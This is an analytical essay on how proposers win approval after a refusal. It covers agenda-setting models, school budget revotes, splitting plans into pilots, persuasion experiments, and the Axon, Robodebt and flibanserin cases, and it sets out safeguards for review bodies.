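The analysis changes when a committee decides by majority and each approved proposal becomes the new status quo. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda-setter who can make a fixed number of proposals in a row and choose each one after seeing the previous vote. Committee members look ahead and vote according to where each choice will lead.

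In their introductory example, three voters and an agenda-setter rank four plans, here called A to D. Plan D is the status quo.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setter | A | B | C | D |
| Voter 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Voter 3 | C | D | A | B |

All three voters prefer D to A. With three rounds of proposals, the agenda-setter still gets A.

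Working backwards shows why. If D is still in force in the last round, the agenda-setter proposes C, and voters 2 and 3 approve it. In the second round, voters therefore know that keeping D will lead to C. The agenda-setter proposes C in that round, and approving it would lead to B in the last round. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so they approve the proposal. In the first round, voters know that keeping D will lead to B, while approving C will lead to B and then A. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they approve C, and the committee reaches A two rounds later.

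The voters could keep D if they all refused every time. But voters 2 and 3 would rather have C than D in the last round, and once all the voters know that, they won't all refuse in the earlier rounds either.

The result depends on a condition that Ali, Bernheim and colleagues call manipulability. It holds if, for every outcome except the agenda-setter's favorite, there is another outcome that both the agenda-setter and a majority prefer. With enough rounds, the agenda-setter can then get its favorite outcome, or very nearly, from any starting point. If the condition fails, the agenda-setter can't do this from some starting points.

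Manipulability generally fails when the committee is choosing a point on a single line. If the middle voter wants 3% and the board wants 10%, no majority will agree to move from 5% to 6%. With three or more separate issues, however, manipulability almost always holds, even if the voters want nearly the same things. It also holds when the agenda-setter can shift money or other benefits between members and no member has a veto. Three rounds are then enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

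An agenda-setter therefore gains by bundling issues, including ones that seem settled. A committee that votes on one safety limit is in a stronger position than one that votes on a package of safety, cost and timing. Still, real committee members rarely know each other's preferences this well or plan several votes ahead, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in the procedure than of what a committee will do.

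### When freedom to reconsider weakens the agenda-setter

*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) reached the opposite conclusion about a similar process. Its agenda-setter also makes every proposal and can replace anything the committee has approved, but there is no fixed last round, and after each vote there is a high chance of another.

In their example, a committee of three divides $10 in whole dollars. The first member is the agenda-setter, and under the status quo the members get $3, $3 and $4. If there is only one vote, the agenda-setter proposes $7, $3 and $0. The second member gets the same $3 as under the status quo and votes for the proposal, which gives it a majority.

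If the agenda-setter can make another proposal, the second member has a reason to refuse a division that leaves the third with nothing. After such a division, the agenda-setter could propose to keep all $10, and the third member would have nothing to lose by accepting. The second member would then lose the $3 as well, and so refuses any division that gives the third less than $3. The agenda-setter can therefore get at most $4, with $3 for each of the others.

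Self-interest is enough to make each of the two voters protect the other's share, because a colleague with little to lose would be easy for the agenda-setter to win over later. Diermeier and Fong proved that, for any finite set of options, an agenda-setter who is likely to get further chances never does better than one who can make only a single proposal. The result depends on majority voting, because the majority holds the agenda-setter back.

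Ali, Bernheim and colleagues trace the disagreement to the deadline. In their example with four plans, the agenda-setter can persuade voters to accept B in the last round because it cannot later replace B with A. Without a last round, voters know that B will lead to A. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so once the committee has reached C, they reject any further change.

They also proved that, when the number of options is finite and no one ranks two options equally, an agenda-setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with no limit. A limit of three attempts could therefore leave a committee worse off than either one attempt or no limit would. The result assumes that approved proposals can be replaced and that voters never tire, so it is a weak argument for letting proposers ask forever. But it suggests that oversight bodies should be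 wary of deadlines, especially ones the proposer sets.

### School budgets that voters refused

School-budget referendums are a good test of these ideas because officials write the proposal, voters can only say yes or no, and the law sets what happens if they say no. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes in 1971. State law let a district hold several budget votes a year. In many districts the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools open, and some Oregon schools closed for months after failed votes.

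Voters approved 69 budgets at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth, so every district in the sample eventually got a budget approved. The approval rate was 62% in the first round, 60% in the second and 76% in the third. If the same voters had kept judging unchanged proposals, the rate would have fallen, because the proposals left for later rounds would have been the less popular ones.

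Yet most school boards changed their budgets very little. Of the 42 budgets that went to a second vote, 16 were identical to the first and 3 were slightly larger. Only 10 were more than 2% smaller. One would expect larger cuts if boards had to keep softening their offers, and more increases if they were leapfrogging. Ladha and colleagues also found no clear sign that boards used the result of one vote to adjust their next proposal, although they had few repeat votes to study.

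Voting seems to have changed more than the budgets did. In some districts the number of No votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, which suggests some people switched from No to Yes as the threat of closure came nearer. Ladha and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one. Turnout was higher the second time, particularly among women with school-age children, who tended to vote Yes.

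The Oregon data better support the prediction about the status quo. Districts whose fallback budget was just too low to run the schools proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts whose fallback was just above that level. Voters also behaved as if their schools received no state aid, so they thought the fallback was worse than it was, which helped boards ask for more. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed that a district whose budget failed could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this guarantee sharply limited the boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

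New York allows only one revote on a rejected school budget. If it fails, the district must adopt a contingency budget and cannot raise more in property tax than the year before. *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022) reports that voters rejected between 0.7% and 2.4% of first budgets each year from 2015 to 2019, but between 16.7% and 33.3% of revised ones. More recent revotes had similar results. Voters passed 21 of 24 in June 2025 (Heiser, 2025, *21 of 24 school budgets pass on revote*). In 2026, they rejected 29 budgets in May and passed 82% of the revotes in June (Belmont, 2026, *New Yorkers back public schools in state's budget revotes*).

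So a budget that has failed once is much more likely to fail than an ordinary budget, but it will probably still pass. In many cases the district has made a real concession. A New York budget that exceeds the state's cap on property-tax increases needs 60% of the vote instead of a simple majority. Of the 24 budgets that failed in May 2025, 17 had exceeded the cap. In June, only six of those 17 districts tried to exceed it again, and the other 11 proposed budgets that needed just a simple majority.

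Whether a budget exceeds the cap matters a good deal. Figures in NYSUT's *Fact Sheet 26-10* (2026) imply that 65% of the budgets over the cap passed at the first vote in 2026, compared with 98% of the rest. Other revotes depended more on who voted. In Mount Vernon, a revised budget passed in June 2026 by about 86 votes, with higher turnout than in May (LaRocca, 2026, *5 Hudson Valley school budgets originally rejected now pass after revisions*).

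The two states differ in too many ways to show what the limit on revotes achieves. New York's fallback is far less frightening than a closed school, and its tax cap discourages large requests from the start. Evdokimov predicts that the right to a second vote could raise average budgets, because a board can ask for a large budget first and a smaller one if voters refuse. In the same model, requiring more votes for approval can also help the board. The stricter rule makes the board's second offer closer to the status quo, so voters who want a bigger budget have more to lose by refusing the first. The New York figures don't test these theoretical predictions.

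### Reviewers who tire, err or leave

In all of these models, reviewers know their own preferences, and those preferences don't change. A safety committee is supposed to apply a standard, but these reviewers judge proposals by their preferences, so the models cannot represent a false approval. Reviewers in the models accept a later offer only because it has improved or refusing has become less attractive, while real reviewers may also accept because they are tired of refusing.

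Proposers have less reason to soften their offers when reviewers tire or make mistakes. If a reviewer's resistance declines with each request, a proposer can repeat the original request and wait for the reviewer to give in. If reviewers occasionally misjudge proposals, a proposer may do better to resubmit the original and hope for a mistake than to compromise.

Turnover has the same effect, because a refusal by one panel is weaker evidence of what the next will accept. If each new panel has an independent 30% chance of accepting the full 10% rise, a board that asks three panels in turn has a 66% chance of getting it without lowering its request.

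## Returning with a smaller version of what was refused

After a refusal, a proposer can try narrowing, which means coming back with a piece of the plan, such as a pilot, a release to a few users or a trial of a few months. This is sometimes a real concession, but the reviewers now judge the piece on its own small risk. If they approve it, it becomes the status quo against which they judge the next piece.

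### How small steps add up

Suppose a health service wants to offer an automated advice line to 50,000 patients. Its reviewers expect the line to seriously harm one patient in 10,000 each year, or five in all, and they refuse. They also have a rule that smaller changes can go ahead if they add no more than one serious harm a year.

The service returns with a request for 9,000 patients. The expected serious harm is 0.9 patients a year, so the reviewers approve. A year later the service asks to add another 9,000 patients, which adds 0.9 more. After the sixth approval the line serves 54,000 patients and seriously harms 5.4 of them in an average year. Each request stayed within the limit, but the total harm is higher than under the plan the reviewers refused.

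A percentage limit can be looser still. If each change may raise the existing harm by up to 25%, a line that starts at 0.9 harms a year can exceed five a year after eight more changes. The next 25% increase would add 1.3 harms, more than the original rule allowed for any single request.

Slicing means using narrowing to win a refused plan piece by piece. It would fail against the voters in the earlier school-budget model, who wanted a 3% rise. If the board had asked for 3% first, the voters would have approved it and then refused anything more. Slicing works on reviewers who have no fixed view of the total and ask only whether the next piece is much worse than what they already have.

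Even careful reviewers can end up in that position. The rule may set a limit for each request, and the same kind of limit tempts an English developer to split one site into two applications. The later requests may go to people who never saw the original plan. A reviewer who approved the first 9,000 patients may also struggle to justify refusing the next 9,000.

### Two ways to get a yes

Psychologists have studied two sequences of requests that resemble the stages of narrowing a proposal. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and follows it with a smaller one. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the small request comes first and a larger one follows. A proposer uses both by following a refused plan with a pilot and then asking to expand the pilot.

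Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the effect of making a small request before a large one on women in California in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In one experiment, a caller asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the woman's cupboards to list the products she used. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. With no earlier request, 17% of the women agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving.

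*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that later researchers have never found an effect that large. In its direct replication, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied the opposite sequence in 1975. They asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. When this was the only request, 17% agreed. They first asked other students to work with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. All of them refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip. Merely hearing about the larger task had less effect, since only 25% agreed when the experimenter described both tasks and asked for either one. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. Cialdini attributed the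 effect to reciprocity, in which the requester appears to make a concession and the other person feels obliged to make one in return.

This result has held up better. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the study in Germany and found similar rates of agreement (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, 2021). According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's article *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, their helpers approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus.

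Both effects are small when averaged over many studies. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon put the correlation between technique and agreement at 0.17 for small-then-large requests and 0.15 for large-then-small ones. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 for saying yes (89 comparisons) and 0.08 for doing what was asked (53 comparisons). If about half of all people say yes, a correlation of 0.14 means that roughly 57% say yes when the technique is used and 43% when it isn't.

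### From individuals to committees

The people in these experiments were doing a stranger a favor, usually for a good cause. Dillard and colleagues found that neither technique worked without such a cause, and that starting with a large request worked only if the smaller one followed quickly. An oversight body usually hears a resubmission weeks or months later, so reciprocity probably matters most when a proposer offers a smaller plan during the same meeting.

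The small-then-large effect depends less on timing. The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski reports in his review *Sequential techniques of social influence* that it also survives when a different person makes the second request. The usual explanation is that people who agree to something small come to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees. If so, an outside reason for agreeing should weaken the effect. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues tested this in 1979 by asking people for a 25-minute interview. Of those asked directly, 45% agreed, compared with 64% of those who had already given a five-minute interview for nothing and 33% of those who had been promised $1.50 for it.

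Committee members have an outside reason too, because reviewing proposals is their job. If the explanation is right, that should make them less susceptible. But Dolinski describes experiments in which the people who came to see themselves as more helpful were not the ones who agreed to the second request, so the explanation is a weak basis for predictions.

Majority voting can enlarge or shrink a technique's effect on individual members. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority, its members vote independently, and a technique raises each member's chance of saying yes from 43% to 57%. The committee's chance of approving then rises from 33% to 67%, more than twice the increase for each member. If the technique instead raises each member's chance from 10% to 20%, the committee's chance rises only from 0.1% to 2%. Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer reached a similar conclusion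 from a more general model in *Bias in judgement* (1996). They found that whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on the members' initial views, the type of bias and, above all, how the group reaches its decision.

One group bias seems relevant to pilots. In *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment*, Tweed and Wilkinson (2019) summarize comparisons of individuals and groups for medical schools that use panels to decide which students may advance. Groups were more prone than individuals to keep investing in something because of what they had already spent on it. A medical school panel, for example, may hesitate to fail a weak student who has reached the final year. A committee could easily feel the same about a pilot whose equipment is already bought and staff already trained. But Tweed and Wilkinson also report that a group's initial preference can persist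 after new information comes in, which would help a committee stand by a refusal.

The laboratory evidence therefore makes it plausible that the order of requests influences a committee, but it can't show by how much. The arithmetic is a stronger reason to worry about slicing, because it applies even when reviewers are immune to persuasion.

### Axon's drones and cameras

Axon makes the Taser stun gun and is the leading supplier of police body cameras in the United States. It set up an AI ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise, so a vote against a project was not a full refusal, but Axon had committed to consulting the board.

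In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. It said the technology was not reliable enough, and should be far more accurate and work equally well for people of different races and genders before anyone used it. It also wanted communities to decide openly whether their police should have it. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

The board's next major dispute was over a Taser-armed drone. Axon first raised the idea more than a year before the dispute became public, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. Police would use the drone to disarm someone from a distance when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Axon proposed a limited pilot, and in spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against it. Its members worried that police would misuse the drones, use force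 more readily and do the most harm in already overpoliced communities. Because Axon was free to ignore the vote, the board also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

A few weeks later, on June 2, Axon announced a much larger plan. After the mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, it wanted to place Taser-armed drones in schools and other public places, with AI-assisted camera surveillance to activate them. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the board had spent over a year on the drone project without considering mass shootings. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, compared the drones to fire sprinklers. He had already proposed drones in schools in a 2019 book, according to Fortune (2022).

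Nine board members resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had gone ahead after they pleaded with it to pull back, and that the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They also objected to the surveillance, which they had warned Axon against for years. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said the announcement was meant to start a conversation and that Axon was "pausing work on this project" to consult further. The Markup later found that Axon had bought a company that makes military drones.

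The drone dispute was almost the reverse of slicing. The board opposed a small proposed pilot, and Axon responded by announcing a larger version. The board could learn little from the pilot's limits about what Axon would eventually want to do with the drones.

Face recognition came back in a narrower form on December 3, 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon cameras worn by up to 50 officers. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) described the aim as assessing the technology's "feasibility and functionality". The trial was due to end that month, and UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that it ran only in daylight.

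The cameras checked faces against a list of 6,341 people the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and a list of 724 people with serious warrants. Ann-Li Cooke, Axon's director of responsible AI, said the company wanted to keep the search "targeted" at people with serious offenses, according to the Daily Excelsior's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The police said the cameras would help keep officers safe. Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch.

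Police1 reported that officers in the trial would not know when the software had matched a face, and that staff would check the matches for accuracy later at the station. This was a real safeguard, because a false match could not lead an officer to stop the wrong person. The police would also learn how often false matches happened. This partly answers the board's objection about accuracy.

It did much less to meet the board's other condition. The police announced the trial the day before it started, which left the public no time to debate it. Axon would not say whose face-recognition model it was using, so outsiders could not look up how well the model worked for different groups of people. According to Decoder.ca's *Edmonton Tests AI Body Cameras Amid Rising Privacy Concerns* (2025), a former chair of the ethics board warned that the technology was advancing without enough public scrutiny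 or independent evaluation.

The trial also left out the most dangerous part of the full plan, which is how officers respond when an alert identifies the person in front of them as violent. Police evidently have such alerts in mind, since an acting superintendent said the cameras would alert police to suspects wanted for serious crimes, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. Good accuracy figures from December would be a reason to take the use of alerts more seriously, but they would not show how officers react to one.

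Reviewing each step separately can also underestimate the growth in false matches. The number of false matches depends on the number of faces scanned multiplied by the number of names on the list. Suppose the cameras scan 5,000 faces a day against 7,065 names, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. That gives about 35 false matches a day. Doubling the number of cameras would add 35, and so would doubling the list, but doing both would add 106. If two reviewers each approved one of these changes after comparing it only with the December trial, their estimates would total about 70, roughly a third less than the full increase.

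In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, published on April 23, 2026, Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto group, called the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada. Citizen Lab described the police as still testing the cameras, which suggests that the work had continued almost four months past its original end date. But a brief notice is weak evidence of what the police were doing.

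### When a pilot is the right answer

If reviewers refuse a plan because it is too big, a smaller plan addresses their objection. If they refuse because nobody knows how risky it is, a pilot may be the only way to find out. Suppose the advice line harms one patient in 50,000 each year, not one in 10,000 as the reviewers believed. The full plan would then cause one serious harm a year, which is within their limit for a single change, and a ban on smaller proposals would leave their mistake uncorrected.

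But a small pilot is bad at detecting rare harms. With 9,000 patients, the chance of a year without serious harm is 84% if the true rate is one in 50,000, as the service hopes, and 41% if it is one in 10,000. A clean result is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. To rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence, the service would need about 30,000 patients to go a year without serious harm. Reviewers learn more from a pilot that measures something common that is linked to the harm, such as wrong advice that a nurse catches in time.

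A pilot's end date determines what happens if nobody acts. When the pilot expires on a fixed day, the status quo returns, and the proposer needs a new approval to continue. Without an end date, the pilot continues unless the reviewers take it away from people who already use it. The date does little good if the proposer can extend it alone.

Before the pilot starts, the reviewers and the proposer should also agree on what they will measure and which results would count as failure. Otherwise the proposer can pick the most flattering result afterwards. If a useless product is tested on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. "Feasibility and functionality" is a reasonable description of a trial's purpose, but it does not specify what result would make the police stop.

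When the pilot ends, the reviewers need to return to the full question. They should compare the next request with the situation before the pilot, and count the harm from everything approved so far. If the advice line's reviewers had set a total limit of three serious harms a year, they would have stopped after the third request, when the total was 2.7. They should also use the pilot's results. If those results were good evidence that the true rate was one in 50,000, the advice line could serve all 50,000 patients within the same limit.

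Someone still has to decide which requests to count together, which is also the hard part of any cumulative review of AI releases. If reviewers define the group too narrowly, the proposer can restart the count by renaming the product or sending the request through another department. Reviewers who define it too broadly may reject a harmless improvement because an unrelated project has already used up the allowed risk.

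## Presenting a refused proposal as a different question

A proposer can also bring back a refused plan in full under a new description. This works because reviewers refuse a plan as the proposer described it. Suppose they turned down the health service's automated advice line because no clinician checked its medical advice. The service returns with an "appointment assistant" that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them how soon they need to see a doctor. The software is the same, and it can still tell someone with a serious heart problem to wait two weeks. But the rule about unchecked medical advice does not obviously apply to a booking tool, a search of the files for "appointment assistant" will not find the earlier refusal, and the reviewers will probably spend the meeting discussing waiting times.

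The new description may also be more accurate. If the software only sorts appointments, the reviewers may have been wrong to treat it as a source of medical advice. So an oversight body can't simply refuse to hear new descriptions.

### How a new description changes votes

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how ideas get onto the government's agenda in Washington. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that his framework is meant for problems that people can think about in more than one way. Specialists develop solutions slowly, in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". Advocates spend years "softening up" officials with speeches, reports and draft bills until the idea no longer seems strange. Then a policy window opens, perhaps because of a crisis or an election, and the advocates present their existing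 solution as the answer to the new problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can use them.

Kingdon's example was urban mass transit, which its supporters promoted as a cure for traffic congestion, then air pollution, then dependence on oil, as each problem came to public attention. A proposer can likewise treat a refusal as one more step in getting reviewers used to the idea. Axon presented its Taser drone as an answer to mass shootings without first having to win the argument for it as a policing tool.

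Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why support can then change so quickly. Most policies have many sides, but people attend to only a few at a time, so opinion can swing when attention moves to another side, even if the facts stay the same. Baumgartner and Jones called the mix of facts and feelings through which people understand a policy its "policy image". A new image also attracts new participants, sometimes including a different decision-maker, and they draw still more attention to it. In the 1950s, Americans mostly heard about nuclear power as cheap electricity and technical progress, but press coverage turned to its dangers well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The new image helped nuclear power's opponents, so proposers are not the only ones who can benefit from reframing.

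William Riker showed how a losing side can win by adding a dimension to a dispute. Suppose five reviewers score a plan on safety and vote for it if their total score is above zero. The proposer then persuades them that fairness matters too.

| Reviewer | Safety | Fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| D | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| E | +2 | 0 | +2 |

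The reviewers refuse the plan by three votes to two when they consider only safety, but approve it by three to two when they also consider fairness, although none of them thinks it is any safer. If safety were a minimum requirement that nothing else could offset, reviewer C would still vote no.

*The art of political manipulation* (Riker, 1986) describes Abraham Lincoln's debates with Stephen Douglas, his Democratic opponent for an Illinois Senate seat in 1858. Lincoln asked whether settlers could keep slavery out of a territory before it became a state. Douglas said they could, which helped him in Illinois but angered Southern Democrats. When he ran for president two years later, the party split over that question, though its members agreed on much else.

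### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, many of which had never happened. It began in 2015, and the government stopped relying on its central method in 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined how the scheme came about.

Australian benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight. The tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over a whole year, so the scheme divided that amount evenly among the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging makes it look as if that person earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it while on benefits. Anyone who did not answer the government's letter, or could not prove what they had earned, could receive a bill.

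The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, came up with the plan. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits policy. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), two DSS officers who heard about the plan in October 2014 thought it was laughable or terrible, but did not tell DHS. In November a DSS policy adviser wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the government could not defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. In December a DSS lawyer wrote more cautiously that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". One official planned to drop the idea. DSS had more or less refused the plan, but nobody told DHS before Christmas.

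At the end of December the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, asked DHS for ways to protect the welfare system against fraud and error. DHS included averaging among its options, and DSS now raised its objection. The brief that Morrison signed on February 20, 2015 therefore warned that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that the two departments should work on that change.

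On February 26 Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, told her DHS counterpart that without new legislation the government could not change how it calculated income. The next day Mark Withnell, the DHS manager in charge of the plan, told two other DSS officials that a revised version would not use averaging. He then had his staff make what the National Anti-Corruption Commission called "cosmetic changes". The version prepared for Cabinet did not mention averaging and contained the sentence "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated." This addressed DSS's objection almost word for word, but averaging was still central to the plan.

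Wilson later testified that she accepted the revised plan because of that sentence, a checklist stating that no new law was needed, and an assurance she believed her DHS counterpart had given her. She concluded that DHS would keep its existing manual method. Her account deserves some caution, because the anti-corruption inquiry found that she misled another investigation two years later. She also said she had discussed the wording with a colleague, who could not remember the conversation.

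The Cabinet committee that approved the plan on March 25 had even less chance of noticing. The plan was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and its members relied mainly on short summaries. The Prime Minister's department had asked for this proposal to be at most three pages plus the checklist.

The figures should have revealed that the new proposal still relied on averaging. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), DHS still planned 866,857 reviews after supposedly giving up averaging. Its savings estimate fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. DHS could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, so in three years it could have completed about a tenth of those reviews. A reader with both versions could have asked how DHS would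 staff the rest.

Warnings continued after the scheme began. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. DHS launched the full online version anyway in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the responsible minister to explain why averaging gave wrong results. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online scheme had dealt with.

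In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked about the scheme's legality. DSS obtained a new internal opinion that averaging was allowed "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, DSS also handed over the 2014 opinion, but said that DHS had since changed the plan to let people correct their income records. The plan had included that opportunity from the start. This time the officials presented the refusal as applying to a different plan. They did not send the instructions given to the 2014 lawyer, which would have shown that the plan was the same. The Ombudsman did not question the legality of averaging in his April 2017 report, and ministers used the report to defend the scheme for years.

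Tribunal members overturned some individual debts because averaging could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases and kept using the method. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, and DSS never had it finalized. The government abandoned the method only after the Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019, during a court challenge. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled debts of A$1.751 billion.

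Later inquiries disagreed about who had knowingly misled whom. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that he had deliberately misled DSS, but thought it reasonably possible that he had come to believe the plan was legal by the time it reached Cabinet. Withnell's lawyers argued that there was too little evidence of what he had told the DSS officials. The Anti-Corruption Commission also found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both officials' behavior as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

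The 2026 inquiry cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The Royal Commission had earlier found some of his evidence untrue, and he rejected its criticisms of him as "wrong" and "unsubstantiated", according to The New Daily (2023).

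The anti-corruption inquiry's account of what Withnell's staff believed shows how people can sincerely reframe a plan and still hide the feature that led to its refusal. DHS had long used averaging as a last resort, after an officer had looked for better evidence and found none. Staff came to see averaging for people who did not answer a letter as the same last resort, even though no one in the new scheme looked for better evidence first.

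### Flibanserin

The company seeking approval for flibanserin, a daily pill for low sexual desire in women, changed both the argument and the evidence. Boehringer Ingelheim had first developed the drug as an antidepressant. In 2010 a panel of outside advisers to the FDA voted unanimously against it, and the agency refused approval. Sprout Pharmaceuticals then bought the drug and resubmitted it in 2013 with a third major trial, but the FDA refused again. Sprout returned in 2015 with more safety data. The advisers backed approval by 18 votes to 6, and the FDA approved the drug that August.

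Flibanserin's benefit was modest. In three trials, women taking it had 0.5 to 1 more satisfying sexual events a month than women taking a placebo, according to Consultant360's *"Female Viagra" Gets FDA Panel Approval*. The drug could also cause low blood pressure and fainting, especially when taken with alcohol or certain other medicines. Scientific American reported that some of the 2015 advisers worried patients might faint while driving.

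Meanwhile, Sprout was funding Even the Score, a campaign that MediaPost's *FDA Panel Recommends Approval For Controversial Female Libido Pill* described as a coalition of 24 organizations. The campaign argued that the FDA had approved several drugs for men's sexual problems and none for women's. WGBH's *Advisers to FDA Recommend Agency Approve Drug to Boost Female Libido* (2015) reported that the FDA denied holding women's drugs to a higher standard. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that more than 30 members of the public spoke for the drug at the 2015 meeting, and The Week's *FDA panel backs 'female Viagra' approval, controversially* reported that Sprout had flown some supporters in. The president of the National Organization for Women opened her testimony with the principle of equality for women (*NOW Testifies before FDA Committee*, 2015). But the National Women's Health Network, which takes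 no money from drug companies, supported the refusals.

There is a good case that the evidence and the restrictions explain the approval. After the second refusal, the FDA asked Sprout for further safety studies, including one on how well women could drive the morning after a dose, and Sprout provided them. The 18 advisers also supported approval only with safeguards beyond a warning label, as Sprout acknowledged in its own statement in Science Codex's *FDA advisory committee recommends approval of flibanserin for female sexual desire disorder*.

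Critics thought the campaign had swayed the FDA. The main evidence of benefit was not new, because the third trial had already been part of the application that the agency refused in 2013. The legal powers to restrict the drug were not new either, since Congress had given them to the FDA in 2007. Something else must have changed between the last two decisions. It could have been the new safety data, or how much the reviewers valued a small benefit after two years of hearing that refusal was sexist. Both may have contributed, and the votes don't show which mattered more.

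The fairness argument was about the standard the FDA applied, and was not evidence that flibanserin worked better or was safer than the FDA had thought. To test the argument, the FDA could have compared the benefits and risks it accepted in men's drugs with those of flibanserin. Counting the drugs approved for each sex was a poor substitute, because drugs such as Viagra treat a physical difficulty with erections, while flibanserin was meant to increase desire.

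### What the first decision missed

Not every new frame is a trick. Ryan, in an essay on Riker and the policy theorist Deborah Stone, argues that people who habitually "unmask" political arguments as manipulation misunderstand how policy is made and threaten democratic deliberation. Kingdon's transit supporters made a valid argument each time they changed their case. Trains can reduce pollution as well as congestion, so a committee that had refused a rail line after considering only traffic would have underestimated its value.

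A reframed proposal deserves a fresh decision if it raises a consequence, a group of people or a comparison that the first reviewers left out and that could have changed their answer. The patients who testified for flibanserin may have met that test. A trial can measure the change in satisfying sexual events, but reviewers still have to judge how much that change matters, and patients know something about that. Reviewers should still answer the original objection, because testimony about how distressing a condition is can justify accepting more risk but doesn't reduce a patient's risk of fainting.

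Reviewers can also ask whether they would apply the new framing to other proposals. If the FDA had been too strict with women's drugs, it should have reconsidered its other refusals of such drugs. If it would apply the argument only to the company that raised it, the standard has probably not changed.

All of this requires a good record of the first refusal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. That would not have been enough in 2015, when the checklist already had a place for the answer and officials gave the wrong one. The Royal Commission also recommended that departments attach any legal advice on the question to the versions they circulate to ministers and other agencies. This would have done more, because ministers would have had the 2014 advice next to the claim that no new law was necessary.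 The government has since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

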